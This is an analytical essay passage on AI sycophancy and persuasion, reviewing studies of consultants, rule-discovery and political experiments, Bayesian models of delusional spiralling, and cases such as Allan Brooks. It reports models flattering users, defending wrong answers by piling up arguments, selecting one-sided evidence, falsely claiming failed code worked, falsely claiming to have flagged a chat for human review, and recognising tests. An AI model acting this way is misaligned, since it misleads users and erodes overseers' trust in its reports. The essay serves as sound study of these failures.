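The ratings are more worrying for a field that has to filter arguments. When consultants without AI got the answer wrong, their recommendations were rated 5.3 on average. After adjusting for other differences between people, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that wrong recommendations from consultants with AI scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher. That would put them at around 7, while correct recommendations written without AI averaged 6.0. A manager who chose between reports by how well argued they seemed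 would tend to prefer a wrong one written with AI to a right one written without it. Only about 20 people without AI got the answer wrong, so the exact gap is uncertain.

GPT-4 did much better in the other part of the study, where 385 consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks, such as proposing products and writing a press release. Those with AI completed about 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. Human graders gave their work an average of 5.7 to 5.9 out of 10, compared with 4.4 for work done without AI. These are large benefits, and most consulting may be more like these tasks than like a problem chosen so that the model would fail.

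But the shoe tasks had no right answer, so quality was measured by graders' opinions. In the brand task, graders also preferred the AI-assisted recommendations, even though these were wrong more often than the unassisted ones. The AI-assisted shoe ideas may have been better, since people with experience in footwear design also favoured them in a further check. Yet if graders can judge an AI strategy paper only by how good it looks, a higher score could come from better thinking or better presentation.

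### When experts challenge the answer

An expert can question a model instead of just accepting its recommendation. In Jones's experiments, conversation seemed to help people distinguish true answers from false ones. "GenAI as a Power Persuader," a study led by Steven Randazzo, found a less encouraging pattern among 72 BCG consultants who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The study examined all 4,339 prompts and the model's replies.

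According to Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, when consultants asked GPT-4 for clarification or justification, it first supplied more statistics in favour of its original conclusion. If they kept pressing, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be more careful, but did not change its recommendation. If they continued, it used a wider range of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and then said the consultant had not provided any financial data.

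An expert who asks a colleague to justify a claim expects the colleague either to show why it is true or to withdraw it. If a model instead produces more arguments whether or not the claim is true, its reply gives the expert little reason to become more confident, but may well make them feel more confident. This is hard to guard against in philosophy, where people can usually answer a challenge only with another argument.

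The study shows that GPT-4 used these tactics, but not how often they changed an expert's mind. It also does not prove that the model resisted harder because consultants pushed harder, since they may have pushed hardest in conversations that were already going badly. The study and the experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues should not count as fully independent evidence, because they share several researchers and used the same firm, model and kind of task.

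Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, raises two other objections. The model dates from 2023, and he is not sure that the task has a correct answer. A business student might also defend their analysis against a professor. The second objection matters less for the brand experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, because more than four in five consultants without AI independently reached the intended answer. But if experts cannot agree on whether a strategic question has a right answer, they also cannot agree on whether a model that defends its answer is wrong to do so.

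His point about the model's age is a good one. Greenblatt found that more recent models often admitted problems as soon as he asked about them, which is nearly the opposite of what these consultants saw. But GPT-5 never conceded in Jones's experiments, where it was instructed to defend an answer. How a model responds to a challenge seems to depend heavily on its training and instructions, so an expert cannot assume that what worked with one model will work with the next.

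Randazzo and his colleagues advise people to check facts outside the conversation and to have a separate AI criticise the first one's output. For the consultants, the first of these could have been as simple as going back to the interview notes. A philosopher can look up what another philosopher wrote, but has no notes that contain the answer. (How well separate reviewers work, human or AI, is the subject of a later section.)

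### When the experts are worse than the AI

In the tasks discussed so far, experts were wrong to defer to AI, but in others the mistake is to overrule it. *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026) describes a study by Felipe Csaszar, a professor of strategy at the University of Michigan, and two colleagues. They asked AI models, 346 managers and three investors with MBA training to predict which of 30 technology ventures would raise more money through crowdfunding. The ventures launched after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have known the results.

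At best, people correctly picked which of two ventures would raise more money about three times in five, when guessing would be right half the time. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right nearly four times in five. Combining its judgments with people's lowered its accuracy, because the people mostly added errors. Experts would have made better predictions by letting this model persuade them than by trusting their own judgment.

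However, fundraising is an odd test of strategic judgment, because ventures raise money by persuading backers. A model might be good at predicting which pitch people will like and much worse at predicting which company will make a useful product. Csaszar also cautions that the study covered one specific setting.

Heise online's *AI as boss* describes an earlier experiment that tested decisions instead of predictions. Researchers at Cambridge's business school had 344 students and bank managers in Asia run a company in a simulation of the American car industry. GPT-4o did better than the human players on many measures, but coped badly with unexpected events. Players in a simulation can see the consequences of their decisions, and researchers can rerun the same market with someone else in charge, but neither is possible when a government decides how to regulate AI.

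These results suggest that experts may not easily learn when to be sceptical. The BCG consultants would have done better on the brand task if they had trusted GPT-4 less, whereas Csaszar's managers should have trusted Gemini more. Both groups were working on familiar kinds of business problems. The AI's accuracy differed between the two cases, but the researchers knew this only because they had the answers.

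People who work in national security face similar problems, and their training doesn't guarantee protection against persuasive errors either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2014 study by Valerie Reyna and colleagues in which intelligence analysts were more influenced than college students by whether outcomes were described in terms of people saved or people dying. MacAskill's mixed results with AI on macrostrategy suggest that some strategists can see when a model's work is poor, but he could only report the weaknesses he noticed.

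### Why a forecasting record is only partial evidence about strategy

Forecasting is the part of strategy with the best feedback. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests in which AI systems and people estimate the probability of future events and receive a score once the outcome is known. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

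Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the previous season. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also suggests that AI has caught up. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new models with forecasts that people made in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating. Good Judgment sells the services of superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. The objection does not apply to the Metaculus contest, where professionals and bots competed in the same season.

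This record supports the optimists, since many arguments in strategy depend on forecasts. If a strategist claims that a rival country will have a certain chip within two years, a good forecasting bot can provide an independent estimate. If strategists routinely checked claims this way, they would reject some weak arguments that now survive because nobody has tested their factual premises.

The contest also shows why feedback is valuable. A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question below the professionals, while a team of the ten best bots almost matched them. Metaculus could tell which bots were good because it had scored their forecasts. Someone who asks 274 models whether to pause AI development has no such scores for their strategic advice. They might pick the ten with the best forecasting records, but they would have to assume that good forecasters also give good strategic advice.

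That assumption is doubtful partly because a forecasting contest doesn't test persuasion. A bot that gives an event a 70% chance receives the same score whether its explanation is brilliant or nonsense. In strategy, people have to judge the explanation itself, and a model that forecasts very well could still write misleading arguments. Strategists also have to set goals, including how much economic growth to give up for a lower risk of disaster, and no outcome can show that they chose the wrong trade-off.

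Even the factual side of strategy is often impossible to score, because people see only the results of the option they choose. Suppose one strategist puts the risk of catastrophe from racing ahead at 10% and another puts it at 2%, while both think that pausing would reduce it to 1%. The first will be much more inclined to recommend a pause. If the country races and avoids catastrophe, the evidence favours the second strategist by only 1.09 to 1, because the first had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 98%. Nobody learns whether they were right about pausing.

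If the country could race twenty separate times without a catastrophe, the ratio would rise to about 5.5 to 1, which is still not overwhelming. But it can race only once. The two strategists will have to convince other people with arguments long before events could show which of them is right, and either can ask an AI to help write those arguments.

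## How sycophancy raises confidence without bringing people closer to the truth

A strategist who asks an AI to help write an argument usually has a conclusion in mind. In most of the experiments described so far, the AI defended an assigned answer, and the danger was that it would talk people into a mistake. A sycophantic model can do harm without changing anyone's mind, by returning a person's weak argument with better wording, more examples and an assurance that it works.

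If a persuasive model talked many philosophers into the same mistake, surveys would show their views converging on it. If the model instead agreed with each philosopher, a utilitarian and a Kantian would both become more confident in their own views. Surveys would then show the same split of opinion as before AI, but each side would be harder to persuade.

Sycophancy can also weaken the filtering of ideas that happens before any reader or reviewer sees a paper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that philosophers have 20 sound ideas and 80 weak ones. After talking to a critical colleague, they drop half of the weak ideas and a tenth of the sound ones. They submit 18 sound papers and 40 weak ones, so 31% are sound. If they talk to an encouraging model instead, they drop only a tenth of the weak ideas and a twentieth of the sound ones. They then submit 19 sound papers and 72 weak ones, so only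 21% are sound, and reviewers have almost twice as many weak papers to catch.

### Why more evidence may not help

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as a problem with the evidence people see. They imagine a user who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. The user tells a chatbot a hypothesis, and the chatbot replies with an example. An unbiased chatbot would draw its example from the world as it is. A sycophantic chatbot instead gives the sort of example that would be common if the user were right, and the user mistakes it for an ordinary sample.

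The proof that this gets people nowhere on average is short:

1. Let p(h) be the probability that the user gives to hypothesis h before the conversation. The user names one hypothesis, h\*, and names each one as often as they believe it. If they think a hypothesis is 30% likely, they have a 30% chance of naming it.
2. The chatbot picks example d with probability p(d | h\*), which is how likely d would be if h\* were true.
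3. The user's new belief in any hypothesis h is p(d | h) p(h) divided by Σ p(d | h′) p(h′), a sum over all the hypotheses.
4. Across many such users, the overall chance of seeing d is Σ p(d | h\*) p(h\*). This is the same sum as the one in step 3.
5. To get the average new belief, multiply the new belief after each example by the chance of seeing that example, and add up the results. The two sums cancel and leave p(h) times the total probability of all possible examples. That total is 1, so the average belief is p(h), exactly what it was before.

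The true state of the world appears nowhere in this calculation, so it has no way to pull beliefs towards it.

For example, suppose users start out 50% confident in a false theory and 50% confident in a true one. An example that favours the false theory has a 60% chance of turning up if that theory is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. After one example, users who name the false theory will be 52% confident in it on average, and users who name the true theory will be 48% confident in the false one. The average across both groups is still 50%. With an unbiased chatbot, both groups would average 48% confidence in the false theory, and that figure would keep falling as they saw more examples.

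An individual user, by contrast, approaches certainty if they keep naming the same hypothesis, because the chatbot keeps supplying examples that fit it. If 30% of users began by naming the true theory, about 30% would end up sure of it, and the rest would be just as sure of something false.

The average stays the same if people name each theory in proportion to how strongly they believe it. Many people would instead always name their favourite, and then the average does move. Someone who is 60% sure of the false theory and always names it would be 61.5% sure of it, on average, after one example. A field that already leaned the wrong way would therefore lean further. The result also assumes that the user is unaware of the bias. A user who knew that the chatbot had picked an example to fit the theory they named would learn nothing from it.

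In philosophy, the examples could be cases that test a theory. Suppose someone proposes that promises bind us because other people rely on them. A chatbot could offer a promise to return a borrowed car, a wedding vow and a business contract. These are all real binding promises that fit the theory, but none distinguishes it from its rivals. A promise made to a dying man with no witnesses would distinguish them, because nobody is left to rely on it after he dies.

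### Searching for a rule with a chatbot's help

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but most people who see this sequence think of a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated their hypothesis and rated how likely it was to be right. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, supplied the second and third sequences, with instructions that differed between groups.

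| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave even numbers from a random list, whatever the participant thought | 29.5% |
| Gave sequences that fitted the rule but broke the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Gave sequences that fitted both the rule and the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% |
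| Ran the game in its usual way | 5.9% |

People who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as those who saw random examples. Their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, while the confidence of those who saw random examples fell by 56.8 points. A chatbot instructed to confirm what people thought raised confidence by 9.5 points, and the ordinary chatbot was statistically about the same as this one on both measures.

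Most people in the random group failed too, but they had good reason to become less sure. They had seen sequences that contradicted their first idea and had not yet found a better one.

In the random group, 16.1% of people never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the group whose hypotheses the chatbot confirmed. Those who left may have found the task most confusing, which would make the random group look more successful than it was. But dropout could not explain the main results. Even if a fifth of the random group had left without an answer and all of them would have failed, about 24% of the group would still have found the rule. And if confidence had not changed among those who gave no rating, the group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points.

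The more serious gap is that nobody did the task without AI. Wason's original participants, who thought up their own test sequences, also mostly chose ones that fitted what they already believed, so the ordinary chatbot's examples may have been no worse than theirs. The experiment shows that the chatbot failed to provide a correction that random examples would have provided. It doesn't show that the chatbot made people reason worse than they would have alone, which an absolute slowdown in philosophy would require.

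### Selection matters more than praise

The group that received the most praise did not do worst, which suggests that the ordinary chatbot's poor result came from its choice of examples rather than its enthusiasm. This doesn't show that praise helps, because with about a hundred people per group, the gap between 11.8% and 5.9% could easily be due to chance.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* provides further evidence of this from an experiment on attitudes to ranked-choice voting. Researchers separately varied whether an AI returned biased information and whether its tone was sycophantic. Biased information strongly affected people's attitudes, while a sycophantic tone had a smaller effect. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less affected by either, which fits the earlier evidence that knowledge of a question gives some protection.

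Praise can still mislead people if they overestimate how much it tells them. Batista and Griffiths open their paper with an exchange in which someone described the plan for a paper about sycophantic AI to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which called the idea "strong, timely, and high-impact". The model may well have been right, but if it would have said much the same about a bad idea, its praise was weak evidence that this one was good. Suppose a fifth of a philosopher's ideas are sound, and a model praises 95% of the sound ones and 90% of the weak ones. After hearing praise, the philosopher should raise their confidence in an idea from 20% to 21%. If they treat the model like a reader who approves of 80% of sound ideas and 20% of weak ones, they will raise it to 50%.

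Asking for objections may offer only limited protection. In the table, sequences that contradicted the participant's hypothesis led to the right rule less than half as often as random ones did. One likely reason is that a counterexample to one guess can leave similar guesses standing. The sequence 2-8-14 refutes the idea that the numbers go up by two, but still fits a rule that they go up in equal steps. A random sequence can contradict several assumptions at once, including unstated ones.

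Philosophers have no complete list of relevant cases to sample from. The nearest equivalent might be cases collected for another purpose, such as the disputes that reach a hospital's ethics committee. Asking a model for difficult cases before telling it which theory they will test should also help, because the model can't select examples to fit a theory it hasn't been given.

### How a trusting user becomes certain

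Three rounds are enough to raise someone's confidence a little. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations of 100 rounds to see how often a perfect reasoner would become almost certain of something false. The user and the chatbot discuss a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe, and the user starts out at 50%. Each round has four steps:

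1. The user states an opinion, choosing each answer as often as they currently believe it.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true answer and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. The chatbot chooses a claim to report.
4. The user revises their belief, and the next round begins.

An impartial reply truthfully reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim would most raise the user's confidence in the opinion they have just stated, true or not. The chatbot favors neither answer, so if the user changes sides, it will support the opposite view in the next round. In the basic version, the user assumes every reply is impartial.

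A user can become nearly certain of a false answer even when each message contains very little evidence. A claim that supports the false answer is 1.5 times as likely to come up if that answer is right as if it is wrong, so each one multiplies the user's odds by 1.5. The first raises their confidence from 50% to 60%. After they hear 12 more claims for the false answer than against it, the odds are 1.5<sup>12</sup>, or about 130 to 1, and they are just over 99% confident. A user who started at 10% would need to hear 17 more claims for it than against it to pass 99%.

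This arithmetic treats every message as a separate piece of evidence. If twelve messages all restate one consideration, the user should count it once and raise their confidence only to 60%. It is easy to overcount in philosophy, where a model can express the same intuition through a dozen thought experiments and each can feel like new evidence.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of sycophancy and counted how many users ever became at least 99% sure of the false answer. With an impartial chatbot, hardly any did. When every reply was sycophantic, half did, because the outcome depended on which opinion they happened to express early on. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, significantly more users became that sure of the false answer than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled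 fewer people than a sycophantic one.

Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth helped but did not solve the problem. When the user states the false answer, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the chatbot's two facts supports it, so a sycophantic chatbot can honestly report a supporting fact that often. An impartial one would do so only 40% of the time. A user who states the true answer hears a supporting fact 84% of the time, so truthful chatbots mislead fewer people than those that can invent facts. But a user who keeps stating the false answer will, on average, hear the twelve extra claims they need within about 43 messages.

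Warning users also helped. In another version, where users knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often from its replies, far fewer became certain of the false answer. But when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, significantly more users still did so than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the chatbot agreed so reliably that users noticed and stopped trusting it, so a mildly sycophantic chatbot can be more dangerous to a wary person than an extremely sycophantic one.

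Combining the two safeguards produced the most worrying result for philosophy. Warned users were misled more often by the truth-only chatbot than by the one that could make things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth is harder for users to detect. A model that cites real papers and makes accurate points, but only in support of the user's view, would be hard to recognise as sycophantic.

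The rate of sycophantic replies from real models is less clear than the simulations may suggest. Chandra and colleagues take a rough estimate of 50% to 70% from SycEval, a 2025 study of how chatbots respond when users dispute their answers in mathematics and medicine. But SycEval's count of sycophantic replies includes cases in which a model switched from a wrong answer to a right one. According to Batista and Griffiths, SycEval counted about 58% of its cases as sycophantic, but a model switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases.

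The simulated users also learn about the question only from the chatbot. A philosopher who reads a critic or talks to a colleague gets evidence that the chatbot did not select, and each outside fact of the same strength cancels one of the chatbot's messages. The danger therefore depends on how much of their thinking people do in conversation with a model.

### What happens to people who get agreement

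Real people are not ideal reasoners. They might discount agreement more than the models assume, or enjoy it too much to discount it. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, people briefly discussed gun control with GPT-4o. Some spoke to a version instructed to affirm their views, some to a version that questioned them, and some to the ordinary model. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats.

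People became more certain and more extreme after talking to the affirming chatbot, and less so after talking to the one that challenged them. They also rated themselves more highly, compared with the average person, on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The changes in opinion were small. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that certainty rose by about four percentage points and extremity by less than three. But these changes followed a single brief conversation on a subject that most Americans had already heard argued many times.

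The ordinary GPT-4o did not make people's attitudes significantly more extreme, which the researchers had not expected. This is hard to reconcile with the rule-discovery experiment, where an ordinary chatbot did about as badly as one instructed to confirm. GPT-5.1 may differ from GPT-4o, or models may present both sides more readily on gun control than in a number game. Either way, we can't assume that an ordinary chatbot always behaves like the deliberately sycophantic ones in experiments.

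In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues had some chatbots supply facts on the participant's side and others only validate the participant. The one-sided facts accounted for participants' greater certainty and more extreme views, while validation accounted for their enjoyment. A philosopher who tells a chatbot to stop flattering them may therefore enjoy the conversation less but still be misled by one-sided facts.

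Moral judgments are closer to philosophy than political attitudes are. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models' responses to personal questions with advice from people. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that every one of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Reddit users can misjudge these conflicts, but it would be surprising if they had wrongly blamed the poster in half of these cases.

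Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. On a seven-point scale of how right they had been, those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point higher than those whose chatbot took the other side. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. The agreeable chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which is another case of a model leaving out evidence that would count against the user.

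This experiment can't show how much of the gap came from agreement. According to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o was instructed to treat the user's behaviour either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite. There was no neutral chatbot, so some people may have grown less sure because the critical one argued with them, while the agreeable one had little effect. The published version adds that people often took neutral answers as approval, so a fair comparison would be hard to design. Rathje and colleagues did have a control group and found movement in both directions.

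In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its agreement influenced them just as much. The effect was stronger among those who saw the adviser as objective. People may often mistake an agreeable adviser for an objective one, since participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw the chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and the one that disagreed as highly biased.

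### Why users and training favour agreement

People tend to like sycophancy, so companies have less reason to remove it. In the conflict experiment, people rated the agreeable chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They also trusted its competence and honesty more. Rathje and colleagues likewise found that people consistently chose agreeable chatbots over disagreeable ones.

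These preferences can shape the next model through training on human feedback. Training compares replies a huge number of times, so if people prefer a reply that takes the user's side even slightly more often than an equally good one that doesn't, training will favour siding with the user. Users of the new model then supply the next set of ratings.

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The Verge Today quotes the company as saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and given too little thought to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would change its training methods and the model's standing instructions to reduce sycophancy. The episode is evidence that companies will act when flattery becomes obvious enough to embarrass them, but a one-sided choice of arguments about population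 ethics is much less likely to cause a public complaint.

Training on approval may not be the only cause. Batista and Griffiths suggest three others. A model may treat a stated hypothesis as a request to support it. It may continue a conversation in whatever way best fits what the user has said. Or a stated opinion may override what the model has learned, and studies of models' internal workings provide some evidence for this. If any of these matters much, a model could still pick examples to suit the user even after the company stopped rewarding flattery.

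How a person presents an argument also affects whether a model agrees with it. Kim and Khashabi (2025, *Challenging the Evaluator*) took multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and showed one model the other's answer. Models were more likely to adopt that answer when a user raised it as an objection than when they compared the two answers side by side. They also changed their answers more often when the objection included detailed reasoning, even if the reasoning led to a wrong answer. Philosophers are unusually good at giving detailed reasons for their views, so they may get more unearned agreement than other users. They could try giving a model two opposing arguments without saying which is theirs.

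Over time, agreement from a chatbot might also make criticism from people harder to take. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. The studies concern close relationships, but if something similar happens between colleagues, philosophers could start avoiding the conversations where they are most likely to hear a serious objection.

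### Where the newest models stand

In June 2026 Anthropic published its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a document describing the new model and the company's tests of it. Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had become slightly more common. A model can agree with people less often without getting better at judging their ideas. One that dismisses 90% of weak ideas and 85% of sound ones gives a philosopher almost as little information as one that praises nearly everything.

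Tests have also become harder to interpret, because models increasingly recognise them. Sonnet 5 said significantly more often than earlier models that it might be in a test, though Anthropic found that this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, said this more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. A model that gives frank answers when it detects a test may be less frank with a philosopher who has spent a month on a theory.

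OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

In a biology exercise, teams of specialists used Mythos 5.2 to help plan projects. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model was very capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It overestimated how new minor variations on existing work were. This may be poor judgment rather than sycophancy, but the effect on users could be the same. A philosopher could be told that a small twist on a familiar view was original. Biologists can eventually test whether a variation makes a difference, but philosophers would have to rely on people who know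 the literature.

The independent experiments used older models. The newest model in the rule-discovery and conflict studies was GPT-5.1, and OpenAI has since released several more capable ones. Those studies also relied on a substitute for the truth, such as a hidden rule, a textbook answer or the verdict of a Reddit forum. The political experiments used no such substitute, but they measured how far people's opinions moved, not whether the chatbot had endorsed a bad argument. None of these results shows how often a late-2026 model approves a user's weak argument about ethics or AI strategy.

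Researchers could measure part of this effect without knowing which arguments are weak. They could give a model the same argument three times, presenting it as the user's own, as an opponent's and as no one's, and record how much its verdict changes. An impartial model would give the same verdict each time. This test would detect a model that favours its user, but not one that rates a weak argument as strong whoever presents it.

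## What reports of AI-induced delusions do and do not show

Real people have had delusional spirals like those that Chandra and colleagues simulated, and a few have been hospitalized or died. This is popularly called AI psychosis. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) point out that it is not a formal diagnosis, and that accounts of it mention delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered thinking.

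These cases might be the extreme end of something that also happens to healthy people who develop weak arguments with a chatbot, or they might be a separate problem that only looks similar.

### Allan Brooks and the theory of numbers

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms. Over the next 21 days, he spent about 300 hours talking to the chatbot. He wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*.

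The discussion moved from pi to physics. Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, sees that reply as the point where ChatGPT shifted from fairly accurate explanation to flattery. ChatGPT soon called Brooks's vague idea about numbers and time revolutionary.

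Brooks was sceptical because he had not finished high school. About eight hours after his first question, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT said he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. These checks were less thorough than their number suggests because they all relied on ChatGPT.

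Brooks also asked for proof. ChatGPT had told him that the theory, in which numbers "emerge" over time, could help in fields from logistics to cryptography. It first wrote real programs to break standard encryption, and when these made little progress, it falsely reported that they had worked. Brooks lacked the expertise to notice. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician whom the newspaper consulted, was unimpressed by both the formulas and the programs. He considered it a warning sign that the text mixed precise mathematical terms with informal uses of the same words.

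Brooks now believed he had found a threat to the world's computer security, and he wrote to experts and government agencies. Only one person replied, a mathematician at a US federal agency who asked for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others had not replied because his findings were so serious, which made their silence look like evidence for the theory.

The silence still bothered Brooks. When he asked ChatGPT again whether it had all been a hallucination, it replied that the work was sound. He then described the theory to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which he used for his job. Gemini put the chance that it was true at "approaching 0%". Brooks went back to ChatGPT, and after a long argument it finally wrote that none of it was real.

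Gemini probably did better because it was given the whole story at once, not because it was a better model. When the reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the middle of the conversation, both continued much as ChatGPT had. It is therefore better to ask an AI for a second opinion on a theory in a fresh conversation.

Clinicians disagree about whether Brooks was ill. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks replied that he had used cannabis for decades without psychological problems, and his therapist did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional. If Vasan is right, the case is weaker evidence of how healthy people reason.

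Some of what ChatGPT wrote could mislead an expert too. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes Steven Adler's reading of the full transcript. After Brooks realised the truth, ChatGPT repeatedly claimed to have reported the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it could not do. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew how its systems operated, yet he found the claim so convincing that he asked the company whether it was true. He could settle the matter with one enquiry because someone there knew the answer.

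### Nineteen chat logs

Another case began with philosophy. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes James, a man in upstate New York whose discussions with ChatGPT turned to existential questions. He came to believe that the chatbot was alive and spent $900 on a computer to free it from OpenAI. Reading about Brooks in the newspaper changed his mind.

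An expert would have found James's claim harder to refute than Brooks's, because philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot could be conscious and nobody has a test for it. James's friends knew he was excited about an AI project but didn't know how far it had gone, so they had no chance to object.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who had experienced harm like this. The researchers described 28 kinds of message, such as those in which a user expresses a delusion, and had an AI model label the logs. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

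Nine of the 19 logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, for example about faster-than-light travel. Signs of sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages according to the paper's text, or more than 70% according to a chart caption. Both figures sound worse than they are because they include messages that merely restated the user's point to show understanding, as a good tutor might. A more telling figure is the 37.5% of the chatbots' messages that attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. One chatbot told a user that their insight was the sort of thing that becomes worth billions.

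Moore and colleagues found participants through a survey about harm from chatbots, a support group that Brooks helped start, and journalists. They also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. We therefore can't use the study to estimate how often chatbots contribute to delusions. The study also had no comparison group, and chatbots may flatter other users just as much without those users becoming delusional. If they do, something besides flattery must explain why these 19 people became delusional.

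One candidate is the relationship with the chatbot. All 19 users treated their chatbot as a person at some point. After reading the logs, the researchers thought that this belief often led to other false beliefs, as when someone relied on a supposedly sentient chatbot to make fantastic scientific discoveries. Brooks also came to believe that his chatbot was sentient. A philosopher who uses AI to look for objections usually doesn't see it as a person, so the comparison with ordinary research is weaker.

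### How often this happens

The best clinical figures come from hospital records. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched for AI-related words in the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. In 28 patients, chatbot use seemed to have made the psychosis worse.

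Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and had set off new ones in only three previously healthy people. In six others, the AI had become the focus of the delusion. Brooks seems to fit best in another of their categories, for harmful stories that a patient and chatbot develop together over many exchanges, but they put none of the patients in it. That may be because they worked from clinicians' notes, which rarely record how a conversation unfolded.

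Søren Dinesen Østergaard, an Aarhus University professor who raised the possibility of chatbot-related delusions in 2023, worked on a similar study in Denmark. It covered nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness, according to Fortune (2026). PsyPost reports that a search for terms such as "ChatGPT" turned up notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and concluded that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. Delusions had worsened in 11 cases. Aarhus University's *New research* lists suicidal thoughts and eating disorders among the other common problems.

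OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that could mean about 560,000 people a week, according to Michigan Public.

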